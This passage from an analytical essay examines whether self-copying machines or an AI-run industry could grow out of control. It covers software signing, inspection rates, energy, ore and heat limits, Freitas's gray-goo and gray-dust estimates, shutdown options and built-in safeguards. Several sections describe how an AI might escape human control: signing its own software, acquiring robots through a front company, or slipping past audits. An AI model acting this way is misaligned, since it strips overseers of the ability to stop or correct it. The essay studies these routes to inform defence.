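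Software signing can stop an intruder from running an altered program on a machine. The maker signs each program with a secret digital key, and the machine refuses to run a program whose signature does not match. The intruder cannot sign the altered version without the key. Many industrial devices still lack this check. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* warns that attackers can permanently damage devices that do not verify their firmware, the built-in software that runs them.

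A captor who controls the factory can get around signature checks by building machines that accept a different key or check nothing. The checks also would not stop the manager's order for endless spares, because that order would carry a valid signature. An AI controller with the authority to sign software could sign its own.

Inspectors can look for compromised machines instead, but they have to look at the old ones as well as the new. Suppose that each compromised machine builds one copy a month. Inspectors catch a fraction *c* of the copies before they start work, and each month they also find and remove a fraction *d* of the older compromised machines. The number of compromised machines then changes every month by a factor of

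2 − *c* − *d*

It falls only if *c* + *d* is greater than 1. The table starts with 100 compromised machines.

| New machines caught | Old machines found each month | Compromised machines after a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 409,600 |
| 50 per cent | None | 13,000 |
| 50 per cent | 20 per cent | 2,300 |
| 90 per cent | None | 314 |
| 90 per cent | 20 per cent | 28 |

Catching nine out of ten new machines reduces the total after a year by more than 99.9 per cent, but the compromise still triples in size. If inspectors also search the old machines, even modestly, the compromise dies out. The calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise a compromised machine. They may not be able to if they rely on the machine's own status reports, which can be false, as the readings shown to Stuxnet's victims were.

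Varied designs limit how many machines a single flaw can affect. If a fleet is split equally among five designs that share no hardware or software, a flaw in one design exposes a fifth of the machines. But robots that look different can still share software. Unitree's humanoids and four-legged robots share firmware, according to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in NVD, the American government's database of software flaws, so one flaw affected both.

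Variety also makes premise 1 harder to satisfy, because it lengthens the list of parts. A system that could copy itself would therefore tend to consist of nearly identical machines running nearly identical software. Whoever found a flaw could take control of all of them, whether that was an attacker or the rightful operator trying to take them back.

### Would an AI bother to seize machines?

Forethought observes that many routes to an AI takeover involve AI gaining control of new physical infrastructure. AI runs on chips that eventually fail and on electricity from power stations that people operate. Anyone who wanted to stop an AI system could try to withhold both. To be safe from this, an AI would need its own chip plants, power stations and robots.

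If the AI had money, it could get construction printers through a company instead of stealing them. The company would order the machines, rent the land, hire mechanics and pay suppliers to keep delivering. Theft would alert the owner, and the stolen fleet would lose half its machines in three weeks. In the first stage of Forethought's industrial explosion, AI would already be directing human workers, so taking instructions from an AI would be normal, and few people on the site would have reason to ask where the plan came from.

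This is a strong reply, and it makes the dramatic version of the scenario less likely. It also makes the scenario somewhat less dangerous. A company that depends on employees, banks and courts can lose the support of any of them, so an AI working this way would be no more independent than an intruder with a stolen fleet. The disagreement is then about whether the AI could replace the people it relied on before enough of them refused. At one doubling a year, a company with 1,000 robots would need ten years to reach a million, and it would have to file accounts and apply for permits throughout that time.

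In a fully automated industry, an AI might not need to steal anything or use a front company, because the owners would already have put it in charge, perhaps of the mines, the chip plants and the ordering system. The calculation with 20 separate organisations would then no longer apply, even if they had different owners, because a mine, a chip plant and a power station that used copies of the same model could all go wrong in the same way.

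## From one city to the planet: energy, scarce elements, heat and spread

An AI that ran every mine, chip plant and power station would still depend on the planet for energy, chemical elements and space (premise 6). One city needs little of these by world standards, but spreading over the planet needs a great deal. Machines that weigh tonnes run into different shortages from microscopic machines.

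### Energy for a city and for a planet

The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (trillion watts), according to Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth*. In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lists the energy industry needs to produce a kilogram of various materials. A city of a million people weighs 140 million tonnes, and everything people have built weighs 1.1 trillion tonnes. The table shows how long it would take to produce each of these weights in each material using the world's entire energy supply. The row for motors assumes they are four-fifths steel and one-fifth copper, and leaves out the energy for shaping and assembly.

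| Material | Megajoules per kilogram | Weight of one city | Weight of everything people have built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.8 | 1.6 hours | 1.4 years |
| Steel | 13 | 25 hours | 23 years |
| Electric motors | 18 | 35 hours | 31 years |
| Copper | 37 | 3 days | 64 years |
| Aluminium | 76 | 6 days | 132 years |

A lack of energy would not prevent the rebuilding of a city, even one made entirely of motors. At planetary scale, energy becomes a serious obstacle, and better engineering would not remove it, because the most efficient iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy the chemistry requires.

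Solar panels produce energy, so a better measure for them is payback time, which is how long they take to generate the energy used to make them. For today's panels, this is about a year. If the world used a year's energy only to make panels, those panels would supply another 20 terawatts.

Robots also use energy while they work. In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes that each draws about a kilowatt. If making a 70-kilogram robot takes as much energy as making the same weight of motors, the robot uses that much again in two weeks of work. A million robots need a gigawatt, the output of one large power station. After 14 doublings, that million would become 16 billion, needing 16 terawatts, or four-fifths of the world's current total energy use. If nobody had built more power stations, nearly all of the robots would be idle.

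Power stations therefore have to double as often as the robots do, but they are slow to double. In Binder's model of a solar-powered economy, the steel industry could make all the steel for a second steel industry in 19 days. The equivalent would take machine-tool makers 29 days and solar power the 1.6 years mentioned earlier. If robots did all the work and factories ran almost without a break, the fastest possible doubling time would be about 7 months with today's mix of fuels and 17 months with solar power. In his article for general readers, Binder puts the doubling time without fossil fuels "closer to two years than one".

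Binder found in Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that today's American economy, with its unsuitable mix of industries, could not double its energy output in the first two years after full automation, even if people reinvested everything they could.

A runaway system would have no reason to protect the climate, so it could burn fossil fuels until they ran out. Oil would run short first. Binder estimates that people have extracted about 1.6 trillion barrels and can still recover about 1.5 trillion. Doubling the world's buildings and machines would take 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels, and a fivefold increase would take 2.5 to 3.5 trillion, more than can still be recovered.

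Gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal would last longer. One commenter on Part 1 pointed out that industry can already turn both into liquid fuel. So fossil fuels could probably power about three doublings, though burning them would badly damage the climate.

### Whether ores run short

Copper is probably the metal to worry about most. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use in buildings and machines. An economy twice the size would need roughly another 800 million tonnes, which would have to come from poorer ore.

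In 1900 miners dug ore that was about 2 per cent copper, and now it is about 0.5 per cent. Binder estimates that the copper content would fall to 0.37 per cent by the time the economy had doubled, and to 0.25 per cent at five times its present size. When the copper content halves, miners must process twice as much rock for each tonne of copper, so they need about twice as much machinery.

Copper takes much more energy to extract from rock that contains less than about 0.1 per cent of it. In richer ore, copper forms separate mineral grains that a plant can sort from crushed rock. In ordinary rock, single copper atoms sit inside the crystals of other minerals, and a plant has to break down the whole rock chemically to get them out, which could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. The geologist Brian Skinner described this "mineralogical barrier" in 1976. An economy ten times the size of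 today's would need about 8 billion tonnes of copper in total, but geologists estimate that only 5 to 6 billion tonnes are in ore, including undiscovered deposits. If the economy doubled every year, it would reach that size in a little over three years.

Industry could replace most of the copper with aluminium, which makes up about 8 per cent of the Earth's crust. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large. Iron wouldn't be a constraint either, because the best ores contain only about twice as much iron as the worst.

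Mining is such a small part of the economy that even ore that is hard to mine makes little difference to growth. Binder finds that if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed two to three times as much equipment, the shortest doubling time would increase by about eight days.

His calculation is less reassuring about metals that industry uses in tiny amounts. A commenter worked out that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the economy produces. People would use less as the price rose, but electronics depend on gold. Binder's thin solar panels also depend on scarce elements. Building about 100 terawatts of them, only five times the world's present energy use, would exhaust known reserves of caesium and iodine. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and Binder thinks engineers could design panels without caesium.

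A more radical answer is to design machines that contain only common elements. Freitas and Merkle describe a 1995 proposal by Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt for a colony of robots, called auxons, that would operate in a desert. The robots would be 10 to 30 centimetres long and run on electrified ceramic tracks. Some would scrape up an inch of soil, and others would carry it to ovens that would run at up to 2,300 °C and separate out the ten most common elements. The remaining robots would turn these elements into solar panels and more robots. Lackner and Wendt expected the colony to double every three to six months.

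Restricting the colony to common elements avoids the delay that rare ones caused in one version of NASA's lunar factory. But Lackner and Wendt did not specify what the robots were made of or describe the chip plant, so the doubling time is an estimate for a machine that nobody has fully designed. Hydrogen would also tend to leak from the ovens and might explode in air.

### Growth at the edge

Even with unlimited energy and ore, a growing colony can run out of room. Suppose a factory stands on a square plot, gets its materials from the soil beneath it and builds each copy on a neighbouring plot. The number of factories doubles normally for the first few generations. After that, the factories in the middle have neighbours on every side, so only those at the edge have room to build copies.

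For one such layout, Freitas and Merkle give the number of factories after *n* rounds of copying as

*P* = 2*n*² − 6*n* + 8

which matches ordinary doubling for the third and fourth rounds and then falls behind.

| Rounds of copying | Factories if all can reproduce | Factories if only the edge can |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 28 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 148 |
| 20 | 1 million | 688 |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 1,628 |

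Starting new colonies far from the old one gets around this. Suppose auxons cover one square kilometre of the Sahara, which has an area of about 9 million square kilometres. If the colony doubled every six months, it would fill the desert in less than 12 years. If its edge could advance only one kilometre every six months, it would need about 850 years. With 10,000 colonies spread evenly over the desert, each would have to fill only 900 square kilometres, which would take about eight and a half years at the same speed, but somebody would first have to build and deliver them.

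Large machines can travel by lorry or ship, so they have a way to escape this limit as long as roads and ports stay open to them. Scattered colonies also slow down eventually, when they run into one another. Freitas and Merkle use a standard formula from ecology for this stage:

growth rate = *R* × *N* × (1 − *N*/*K*)

Here *N* is the number of machines, *K* is the most the environment can support, and *R* is their growth rate when there is plenty of room. When *N* reaches nine-tenths of *K*, each machine multiplies at only a tenth of its original rate.

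### Freitas's calculation for microscopic machines

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) gives the fullest calculation of a planetary runaway. Its microscopic machines, made largely of diamond-like carbon, would attack living things for their carbon and energy. Life is about 23 per cent carbon by weight, compared with only about 0.03 per cent for the Earth's crust. The plants and animals on an average square metre of land contain about ten times as much energy as visible sunlight delivers to it in a clear eight-hour day.

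Freitas starts with unlimited growth. If the machines weigh *M*₀ at the start, their weight after *t* seconds is

*M* = *M*₀*e*^(*t*/*τ*)

where *τ* is the time in which a machine builds its own weight in new machinery. He assumes 100 seconds. The simplest machine he considers possible has about 70 million atoms, and two arms to assemble them, each making about a million placements a second. For comparison, the fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes to divide, and they can digest only certain foods.

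One machine would weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. All the carbon in living things would make about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines, so the time needed is

*t* = 100 × ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ / 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 7,600 seconds

or a little over two hours. This assumes that every part starts work as soon as it is in place. If each machine had to be complete before it began copying, the same growth would take about three hours. With a copying time of 1,000 seconds, which is Drexler's estimate for a general molecular factory, the first figure would rise to 21 hours.

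These times are far too short because the machines also have to reach their food. Freitas assumes that they drift at 10 metres a second, about the average speed of the wind. In 7,600 seconds, they would get only 76 kilometres from where they started. If *R* is the Earth's radius, *v* is their speed and they start from *N* evenly spaced sites, they need at least

*t* = (1/*v*) × √(4π*R*²/*N*)

to cover the planet. This gives 26 days from a single site, which Freitas rounds to 30. From 10,000 sites, it gives about six hours. Distance is therefore a strong limit on an accident in one laboratory and a weak one on somebody who drops the machines from aircraft all over the world.

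Scarce elements could slow copying. In the designs Freitas examined, sulphur makes up between 3.65 and 7.98 per cent of the machine, but only about 0.2 per cent of a human body. A machine might have to process up to 41 times its own weight in living matter to get enough sulphur, so copying could take up to 41 times as long. If each copy took 4,100 seconds, the two hours would become about three and a half days.

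The sulphur shortage would also limit the total number of machines. If they were 7.98 per cent sulphur, all the sulphur in living things would be enough for only a tenth of the machines that the carbon would allow, and the rest of the sulphur would have to come from soil or rock. A designer who knew this would try to use less sulphur, and Freitas calls the existing designs primitive.

### Waste heat

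Freitas thought that heat was a tighter limit than distance or sulphur. Every chemical step releases some, and the planet can get rid of it only by radiating it into space. The Stefan-Boltzmann law relates the power that the Earth radiates, *P*, to its surface temperature, *T*:

*P* = 4π*R*²*εσT*⁴

where *σ* is a constant and *ε*, the emissivity, describes how well the surface radiates. Freitas sets it at 0.97, the value for soot, and ignores greenhouse gases. Sunlight supplies 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts, which by itself would keep the surface at 281 kelvin, or 8 °C. At 285 kelvin, the Earth would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more. The machines could therefore release heat at that rate, about 500 times the world's present energy use, while warming the planet by 4 °C.

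The time the self-copying machines need depends on how much heat they release per kilogram. The row for 285 kelvin in Freitas's table gives the shortest possible time for the last doubling.

| Heat released, megajoules per kilogram | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest last doubling, seconds | 5 × 10⁴ | 5 × 10⁵ | 5 × 10⁶ | 5 × 10⁷ |
| The same in ordinary units | 14 hours | 6 days | 8 weeks | 19 months |

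Freitas considers 100 megajoules the most likely figure for machines that people might design in the foreseeable future, and rounds the result to 20 months. He describes this as the time for the whole process, but by his own reasoning it covers only the last doubling. Once the machines reach the heat limit, each doubling involves twice as much material as the one before and takes twice as long, so the earlier doublings add nearly another 20 months.

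Most of the doublings would happen before heat limited the machines' growth. If the machines let the planet warm to 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, they would reach the heat limit at a total weight of 50 million tonnes, about 0.001 per cent of all living matter. In theory, a single machine could multiply to that weight in less than two hours. The remaining 17 doublings would then take about seven months.

Two of the inputs make these times too long. One is the carbon in living things, which Freitas put at 1.1 trillion tonnes. Elhacham and colleagues estimated in 2020 that all living things together have a dry weight of about 1.1 trillion tonnes. Roughly half of dry plant matter is carbon, so the newer estimate implies about half as much carbon as Freitas assumed. That would shorten unlimited growth by only about a minute, but it would halve the time the machines spend at the heat limit.

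The energy figure is a bigger problem. The last column of the table implies that the final doubling releases about 5 × 10²³ joules, yet Freitas calculates in the same paper that burning all life on Earth would release only about 10²³ joules. The machines could get more energy from sunlight, but most of that sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. At 10¹⁶ watts, the planet could get rid of 10²³ joules in about four months, or two months with the newer estimate of biomass. Heat would therefore still stretch the process from hours to months, but probably not to 20 months.

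### Objections from Finney and McCluskey

The paper drew criticism within days. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a message to a mailing list, Finney (2000) objected that the machines would need 20 months only if they were trying to take over the living world unnoticed. He thought that aim made no sense, since people would notice the loss of New York long before they noticed 4 °C of warming.

Finney also thought the machines might release less heat. By Freitas's own figures, plants release only about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. If the machines released 10, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks.

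Bradbury (2000) replied the next day in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*. He had read the paper before publication and agreed that the 20-month case was meant to set a limit, not to be a realistic plan of attack. He disagreed about efficiency because he knew of no evidence that a machine could be both efficient and fast. Living things move many molecules by diffusion, which produces little heat but is slow. He expected early machines to be less efficient than life, which has had billions of years to improve.

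Bradbury's point about speed is a good one, but the machines could copy themselves much more slowly, if that made them cooler, with little overall delay. The heat-limited stage lasts months, and taking an hour per copy instead of 100 seconds would delay its start by only about three days.

In another message, *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, McCluskey (2000) suggested that the machines could move heat from the front, where they were still feeding, to areas they had already consumed. McCluskey did not try to calculate how much this would help. Moving the heat would not itself remove it from the planet, but the stripped land could serve as a hot radiator while the front stayed cool enough for the machines to feed. An area at 600 kelvin radiates 16 times as much heat as the same area at 300 kelvin.

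The sea would be an even better place to put the heat. Freitas calculates that the energy in all living things would warm the oceans and land by only about 0.01 °C if it spread evenly through them. He rules this out because the machines would be touching plants, not deep water, and still air conducts heat very poorly. That is reasonable for loose microscopic machines, but a system that could build pipes and pumps might move more of its heat into the sea.

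McCluskey's other suggestion, which weakens the argument more, is that the machines could destroy the living world without converting all of it. They could turn 10 per cent of what they reached into more machines, and cut up the other 90 per cent and store it for later. Destruction would then spread about ten times as fast for the same amount of heat, taking about 12 days instead of four months. Bradbury wrote his reply before this message, and it doesn't address the point.

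Freitas's paper contains an even clearer case of damage without conversion, which he calls "gray dust". These machines would float in the air, taking carbon from carbon dioxide and energy from the Sun. They would need about 46 minutes to copy themselves because air contains so little carbon. About 370 million tonnes of them, using less than 0.2 per cent of the carbon in the atmosphere, would be enough to block the sunlight. If distance were no obstacle, they would reach that weight in two days. After that they would shade one another, and their growth would no longer be exponential. Freitas considers such machines very difficult to build because they would have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, the four elements that air supplies in quantity.

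Waste heat therefore limits how fast microscopic machines could consume all life, but it does little to limit how fast they could do catastrophic harm.

### Which limits stop growth and which only slow it

| Limit | Machines that weigh tonnes | Microscopic replicators |
|---|---|---|
| Energy supply | Sets the pace from the start, because power stations must double too | Matters little while there are living things to consume |
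| Scarce elements | Raise costs; substitutes exist for most | Could slow copying up to 41 times |
| Distance and room | Slow growth greatly unless machines can start distant colonies | About a month from one site, hours from thousands |
| Waste heat | A ceiling after about six doublings of world energy use, unless the power is solar | Turns hours into weeks or months |

None of these limits would protect a single city. Across the planet, most of them would slow growth without ending it. Growth would end when the machines ran out of living matter, sunlit land or ways to shed heat.

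Microscopic machines that had consumed all living things could in principle then consume rock. Rock contains almost no usable energy, so sunlight would limit their growth, as it does for large machines. Freitas estimates that even if they covered all the land and collected 30 per cent of its visible sunlight for eight hours a day, they would need at least 2.6 years to build up a mass equal to that of the living world. By then they would have used up the top centimetre of every continent.

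For large machines that run on fuel or nuclear power, heat is the firmest limit. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas (1999) estimates that people could safely add at most about 10¹⁵ watts to the Earth's heat, a figure he calls fairly liberal. That is 50 times present energy use, or fewer than six doublings. *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth*, a 2025 blog post, argues that such constraints rule out explosive growth, because better efficiency only leads people to use more energy. But five or six doublings in as many years would be explosive growth by any ordinary standard.

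Solar power raises the ceiling on energy use because much of the sunlight it captures would have warmed the planet anyway. Freitas and Merkle quote Dyson's description of a rock-eating desert machine that produces no waste heat for this reason, although dark panels on pale sand would add some heat by absorbing light that the sand would have reflected. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the researcher Carl Shulman suggests that people might use 5 to 10 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, or about a million watts per person. That is at least ten times Freitas's ceiling, but most of it would be heat that the planet already receives.

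Without solar power, the heat ceiling of 10¹⁵ watts would be enough to run a trillion robots at a kilowatt each, with nothing left for the factories that made them. At 70 kilograms apiece, the robots would weigh about 70 billion tonnes, or 6 per cent of the mass of everything people have built. Their number would have to double four more times to match that mass.

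## Detecting and stopping a runaway system

Heat and shortages of metal would stop a runaway system only after it had become enormous, so people would have to act much earlier. Premise 7 is that they notice too late or act too late. If a system starts with *N*₀ machines and doubles every *T* days, then after *t* days the number of machines is

*N* = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*)

Here *t* is the response time, which includes noticing the growth, deciding what to do and doing it. Ninety days is a reasonable value to try, because investigators took longer than that to find out how intruders had got into the smaller of the Polish heating plants attacked in December 2025.

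People would also need enough defenders to keep the number from rising further. Freitas gives a rule for microscopic machines that works equally well for demolition crews:

defenders = machines × *d*/*τ*

where *d* is the time a defender needs to disable one machine, and *τ* is the time a machine takes to build its own weight in new machinery, about 1.44 times the doubling time. The table starts with 1,000 machines and assumes that each crew disables one a day.

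| Doubling time | Growth in 90 days | Machines after 90 days | Crews needed to hold the number steady, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 19 per cent | 1,190 | 2 |
| 6 months | 41 per cent | 1,410 | 5 |
| 3 months | 2-fold | 1,980 | 15 |
| 1 month | 8-fold | 7,800 | 180 |
| 2 weeks | 86-fold | 86,000 | 4,300 |
| 1 week | 7,400-fold | 7.4 million | 730,000 |

A large city could probably find 180 crews. Finding 4,300 would take an army, and no country could send out 730,000 at short notice. With a 90-day response, the problem therefore goes from manageable to hopeless as the doubling time falls from about a month to a week. The best-supported estimate of the doubling time for a fully automated industry is about a year, which is well within the manageable range.

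If people could stop a runaway system within a day, it would grow by only 10 per cent, even if it doubled every week. They can turn off the power before they know how an intruder got in. When hackers got into Jaguar Land Rover's computers in 2025, the company had switched off its own systems by the day after production stopped.

The other way to gain time is to notice sooner. If people notice the growth when there are *D* machines, and can still deal with as many as *C*, the time they have left is

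*T* × log₂(*C*/*D*)

In the next table, people can deal with up to 100,000 machines.

| Machines when people notice | Time left if they double yearly | Time left if they double monthly | Time left if they double weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 years | 10 months | 10 weeks |
| 1,000 | 6.6 years | 6.6 months | 6.6 weeks |
| 10,000 | 3.3 years | 3.3 months | 3.3 weeks |

Detecting the system at a tenth of the size always gives an extra 3.3 doubling times to respond. That is more than three years if the number of machines doubles every year, but only 23 days if it doubles every week, so better detection adds the least time against the fastest systems.

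### What people could cut off

If the machines depended on something people could withhold, people could stop them without fighting each one. The times below are rough estimates for machines like those in use in 2026.

| What people cut off | When the machines stop working | When their number stops growing | What would get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control signal | Within about a second, if they hold no plan | At the same time | A plan and a good computer on board |
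| Mains electricity | At once if plugged in, within hours on batteries | At the same time | Solar panels, generators, diesel engines |
| Feedstock | Within hours or days | At the same time | Stockpiles, rubble, captured mines |
| Transport | Within hours or days | At the same time | Machines that fetch their own supplies |
| Bought-in parts | Over weeks or months, as they break down | When the stock of parts runs out | Stockpiles, smuggling, substitutes |

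Cutting off a site's electricity is probably the best first step, because a grid operator can do it without understanding the site's software. The effect on heavy industry can also outlast the cut. If an aluminium smelter loses power for more than a few hours, the metal solidifies in its cells, and the plant may need months to restart. But excavators mostly run on diesel, so they could keep digging until they ran out of fuel. Cutting off a whole district would also cut off its homes and hospitals.

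Withholding parts is slower, and it becomes harder as a system makes more of itself. Freitas and Merkle quote a formula from the engineer Friedman for how much a system can build from its outside supplies. If *C* is now its closure, the share of its own mass that it can make, then each tonne of bought-in parts yields

*A* = 1 / (1 − *C*)

tonnes of machinery. At 90 per cent closure, a tonne of parts yields ten tonnes of machines, and at 99.9 per cent it yields a thousand. Friedman's point was that even partial closure is valuable to a manufacturer. For anyone trying to enforce a blockade it is bad news, because a smuggler needs to get so little through. If each one-tonne machine lacks only a one-kilogram controller, 20 controllers in a suitcase are enough for 20 machines, and a 20-tonne lorryload is enough for 20,000.

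An embargo on parts also works better without warning, because a captor who hears about it a month in advance can stockpile parts.

### Limits built into the machines

Designers could make a system easier to stop before anybody lost control of it. The best-known proposals are the Foresight Guidelines, which grew out of a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The people who drafted them, including Drexler, Merkle and later Freitas, had molecular machines in mind and took the early safety rules for genetic engineering as a model. Most of the ideas would work for larger machines too. As Freitas and Merkle reproduce them, the main limits are these:

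- No machine should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment.
- A machine should depend entirely on one artificial fuel, or on "vitamins" that do not exist in nature.
- It should need broadcast signals to copy itself, and in some cases to work at all.
- Its control signals should run through the whole device, so that a piece of it cannot work alone.
- Designers should encrypt any plan that it carries, so that a copying error scrambles the plan.
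- Copying should leave an audit trail.
- Designers should program in an end date.

The encryption rule is meant to stop machines from evolving through small copying errors, as bacteria do. One wrong digit in an unencrypted plan might change only the length of one part, but with a suitable kind of encryption it turns the whole decoded plan into nonsense, so the offspring can't build anything or pass on the error.

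Freeman Dyson, whose 1972 lecture had warned of ecological disaster, commented on the Guidelines and was most interested in encryption "as a safeguard against hijacking". A virus takes over a cell by giving the cell's own machinery new instructions. Dyson raised the question for biologists of whether cells had evolved a way to encrypt their most important genes against this, and whether such encryption might explain why the genes of complex organisms come in separate pieces. He thought the Guidelines were perhaps "a bit too cautious", but that people could relax them later, as they had relaxed the rules for genetic engineering.

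Preventing hijacking is harder than preventing copying errors. A machine has to decode its plan to use it, so it must store the key or receive it from somewhere. A thief who takes the machine apart may find a stored key, and anyone who captures a central service that sends the key has it as well.

End dates need similar care. Freitas and Merkle suggest a clock, or a counter that cuts the machine's power line after a fixed number of copies. A machine under full broadcast control needs neither, because its operator can order it to disable itself at any time. They also point out that limiting the number of generations is not a complete safeguard unless each machine can make only a limited number of copies, and vice versa. If each machine makes at most *k* copies and the line ends after *g* generations, one machine can give rise to a total of

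1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*^*g*

machines, including itself. With five generations, that is 63 machines if each makes two copies and 111,111 if each makes ten. Without a limit on generations, two copies each are enough for endless growth.

The date must also be the same for every copy. If each machine instead expires a year after it is built, the population can continue after any one machine stops. A fixed calendar date inherited by every copy would stop them all together, but if that date was 90 days away, a population that doubled every week could still grow 7,400-fold before then.

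### What a captor could remove

These limits would make an accident much less likely. Freitas and Merkle argue that designers can make the chance of a malfunction as low as they like by adding more safeguards. If ten independent safeguards each failed once in a hundred times, all ten would fail together once in 10²⁰ times. But someone who captures the machine and redesigns it can remove all ten, so this calculation doesn't apply to that case.

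| Built-in limit | If the captor can change the software | If the captor can also redesign new machines |
|---|---|---|
| End date or copy counter | Fails unless it is separate hardware | Fails |
| Encrypted plan | Fails if the captor gets the key | Fails |
| Audit trail | The captor can falsify it, unless outsiders keep a copy | Fails, except for records of outside purchases |
| Need for broadcast signals | Fails if the machine has room for a plan | Fails |
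| Artificial fuel or "vitamin" | Holds | Holds until the captor finds a substitute or another supplier |

The most durable safeguard is to make the machines depend on a supplied substance, because changing a file does not supply it. The substance has to be both hard to make and easy to withhold. Chips are very hard to make, but thousands of dealers sell them, so they would be hard to withhold. A special fuel with only one supplier would be easy to withhold, but a competent chemist might find a way to make it. Office printers are a mild warning, because their makers put chips in ink cartridges to keep out other suppliers' ink and rival companies learned to copy the chips.

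*Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) concedes that a determined and skilled opponent can get around most built-in controls. This later version of the Guidelines therefore puts more weight on monitoring and on an "immune system" of machines that would find and disable dangerous replicators.

### Early detection and active defence

In 2000, Freitas proposed that satellites watch the whole Earth in infrared for unexplained hot spots and that tiny robots regularly sample the land, sea and air. He also called for a long research programme on defences, including ways for defending machines to tell friend from foe.

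He thought defenders would have three advantages while the attacking machines were still multiplying. They could build large stocks of defensive machines in advance. Their machines would only have to attack, while the enemy's would have to copy themselves and hide at the same time. Wrecking a complicated machine also usually takes less effort than building one. If the attackers stopped copying and turned to destruction, only the first advantage would remain in full.

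His example of "gray dust", airborne machines that would block out the Sun, shows how little time there could be to respond. Instruments could detect the dust once it reached 1 per cent of full coverage, about three and a half hours before coverage was complete. The defence would be non-copying robots with fine nets, dropped from a million sites around the world with 88 kilograms at each. They would need about 24 hours to sweep the atmosphere once, so the sky would go dark long before they finished.

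Much better detectors would help only a little. If dust monitors found the machines at a hundred-millionth of a full covering, the warning time would increase to about 14 hours, still less than one sweep takes. Freitas replies that the dust would no longer grow exponentially once it covered the sky, so the defenders could catch up. He also calculates that 10,000 times as much netting, with air flowing through it a hundredth as fast, could filter the whole atmosphere in about 15 minutes. Either way, the plan works only if somebody has already built the fleet.

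Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wanted to give up such research, objected that a worldwide shield of this kind would be too "outlandishly dangerous" to deploy. Jacobstein takes the worry seriously and compares a hijacked defence to an autoimmune disease, in which the body attacks itself. The objection is strong against defensive machines that copy themselves and weaker against Freitas's nets, which could do harm but could not multiply.

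Construction machines would not require such exotic defences. Freitas and Merkle compare the response to the fire service, which starts with a household extinguisher and works up to thousands of firefighters with bulldozers and aircraft. For runaway printers, the equivalents would be a site manager with an off switch, then the grid operator, then police and demolition crews. The comparison suits an accident well, but runaway construction may be harder to recognise than a fire, and the machines' owner may not want them stopped.

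A runaway industry might look like a successful one. Infrared satellites would detect heat from its factories, but other factories are hot too. A million working robots would release only about as much heat as one large power station supplies in electricity, and much of it would come from cities that were already warm. Fast growth would not stand out either. Manufacturers shipped more than twice as many humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026 as they had made in all of 2025, so a company that doubled its output in a year would be growing more slowly than its competitors.

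Inspectors could learn more from records of parts than from heat. A typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers. If a factory bought 60,000 reducers in a year and reported making 9,000 robots, inspectors should ask what happened to the other 6,000 reducers, enough for 1,000 more robots. They could get the sales figures from the gear makers, so an AI controller could not evade the check by falsifying the factory's own records. The method would stop working once the factory made its own reducers, and a large black market in them would weaken it sooner.

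### Whether governments would want to stop it

Binder doubts that governments could hold back a profitable build-out of robots, even if they understood exactly what was happening, and concludes that someone would allow it. An automated economy could be built almost anywhere. If one American state banned the robots, they would be built in another. If the United States gave them up, China could end up with a far larger industrial base, and if both countries gave them up, they would still have to stop everyone else. The reward for building them anyway would keep growing, since a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production.

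The history of bans gives him some support. Jacobstein notes that signatories violated the treaty against biological weapons on a huge scale from the start, and that a ban that stops 99.99 per cent of developers still leaves the other 0.01 per cent. The law professor Glenn Reynolds, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, argues that German missiles hit London, rather than British missiles hitting Germany, because Britain banned private rocket experiments in 1875. His claim seems doubtful, because almost 70 years passed between the ban and the attacks.

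However, Binder's argument is about giving up robots altogether. Shutting down a system that has stopped obeying anyone is a different decision, because even a government that badly wants robots wants them to follow orders. A rival would also gain nothing from an industry it could not control. The decision is harder when the owners insist that everything is fine and the profits are still coming in.

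How far a temporary halt sets a country back also depends on the doubling time. If two equal countries double their industry every year and one stops for 90 days, its industry will be 84 per cent as large as the other's. Many governments would accept that to deal with a serious danger. If industry doubled every month, the figure would be only 13 per cent. Fast growth therefore makes a halt more urgent but also much harder to agree to.

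Governments sometimes act quickly to restrict a valuable technology. Binder mentions that the United States temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Jacobstein credits international cooperation with partly limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, and explains that the raw materials were not widely available. Robot production would be similarly constrained at first, because the machine tools needed to build more robots are in short supply. Governments would do best to agree on limits during those early years, although the danger would be hardest to see then.

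### Robot safety rules in 2025 and 2026

Existing safety rules already contain some of the limits in the Foresight Guidelines, although their purpose is to prevent injuries to people near the machines. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027.

| Subject | What the regulation requires |
|---|---|
| Stopping | Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once somebody has given the command |
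| Power | Each machine must have a way to isolate it from all energy sources |
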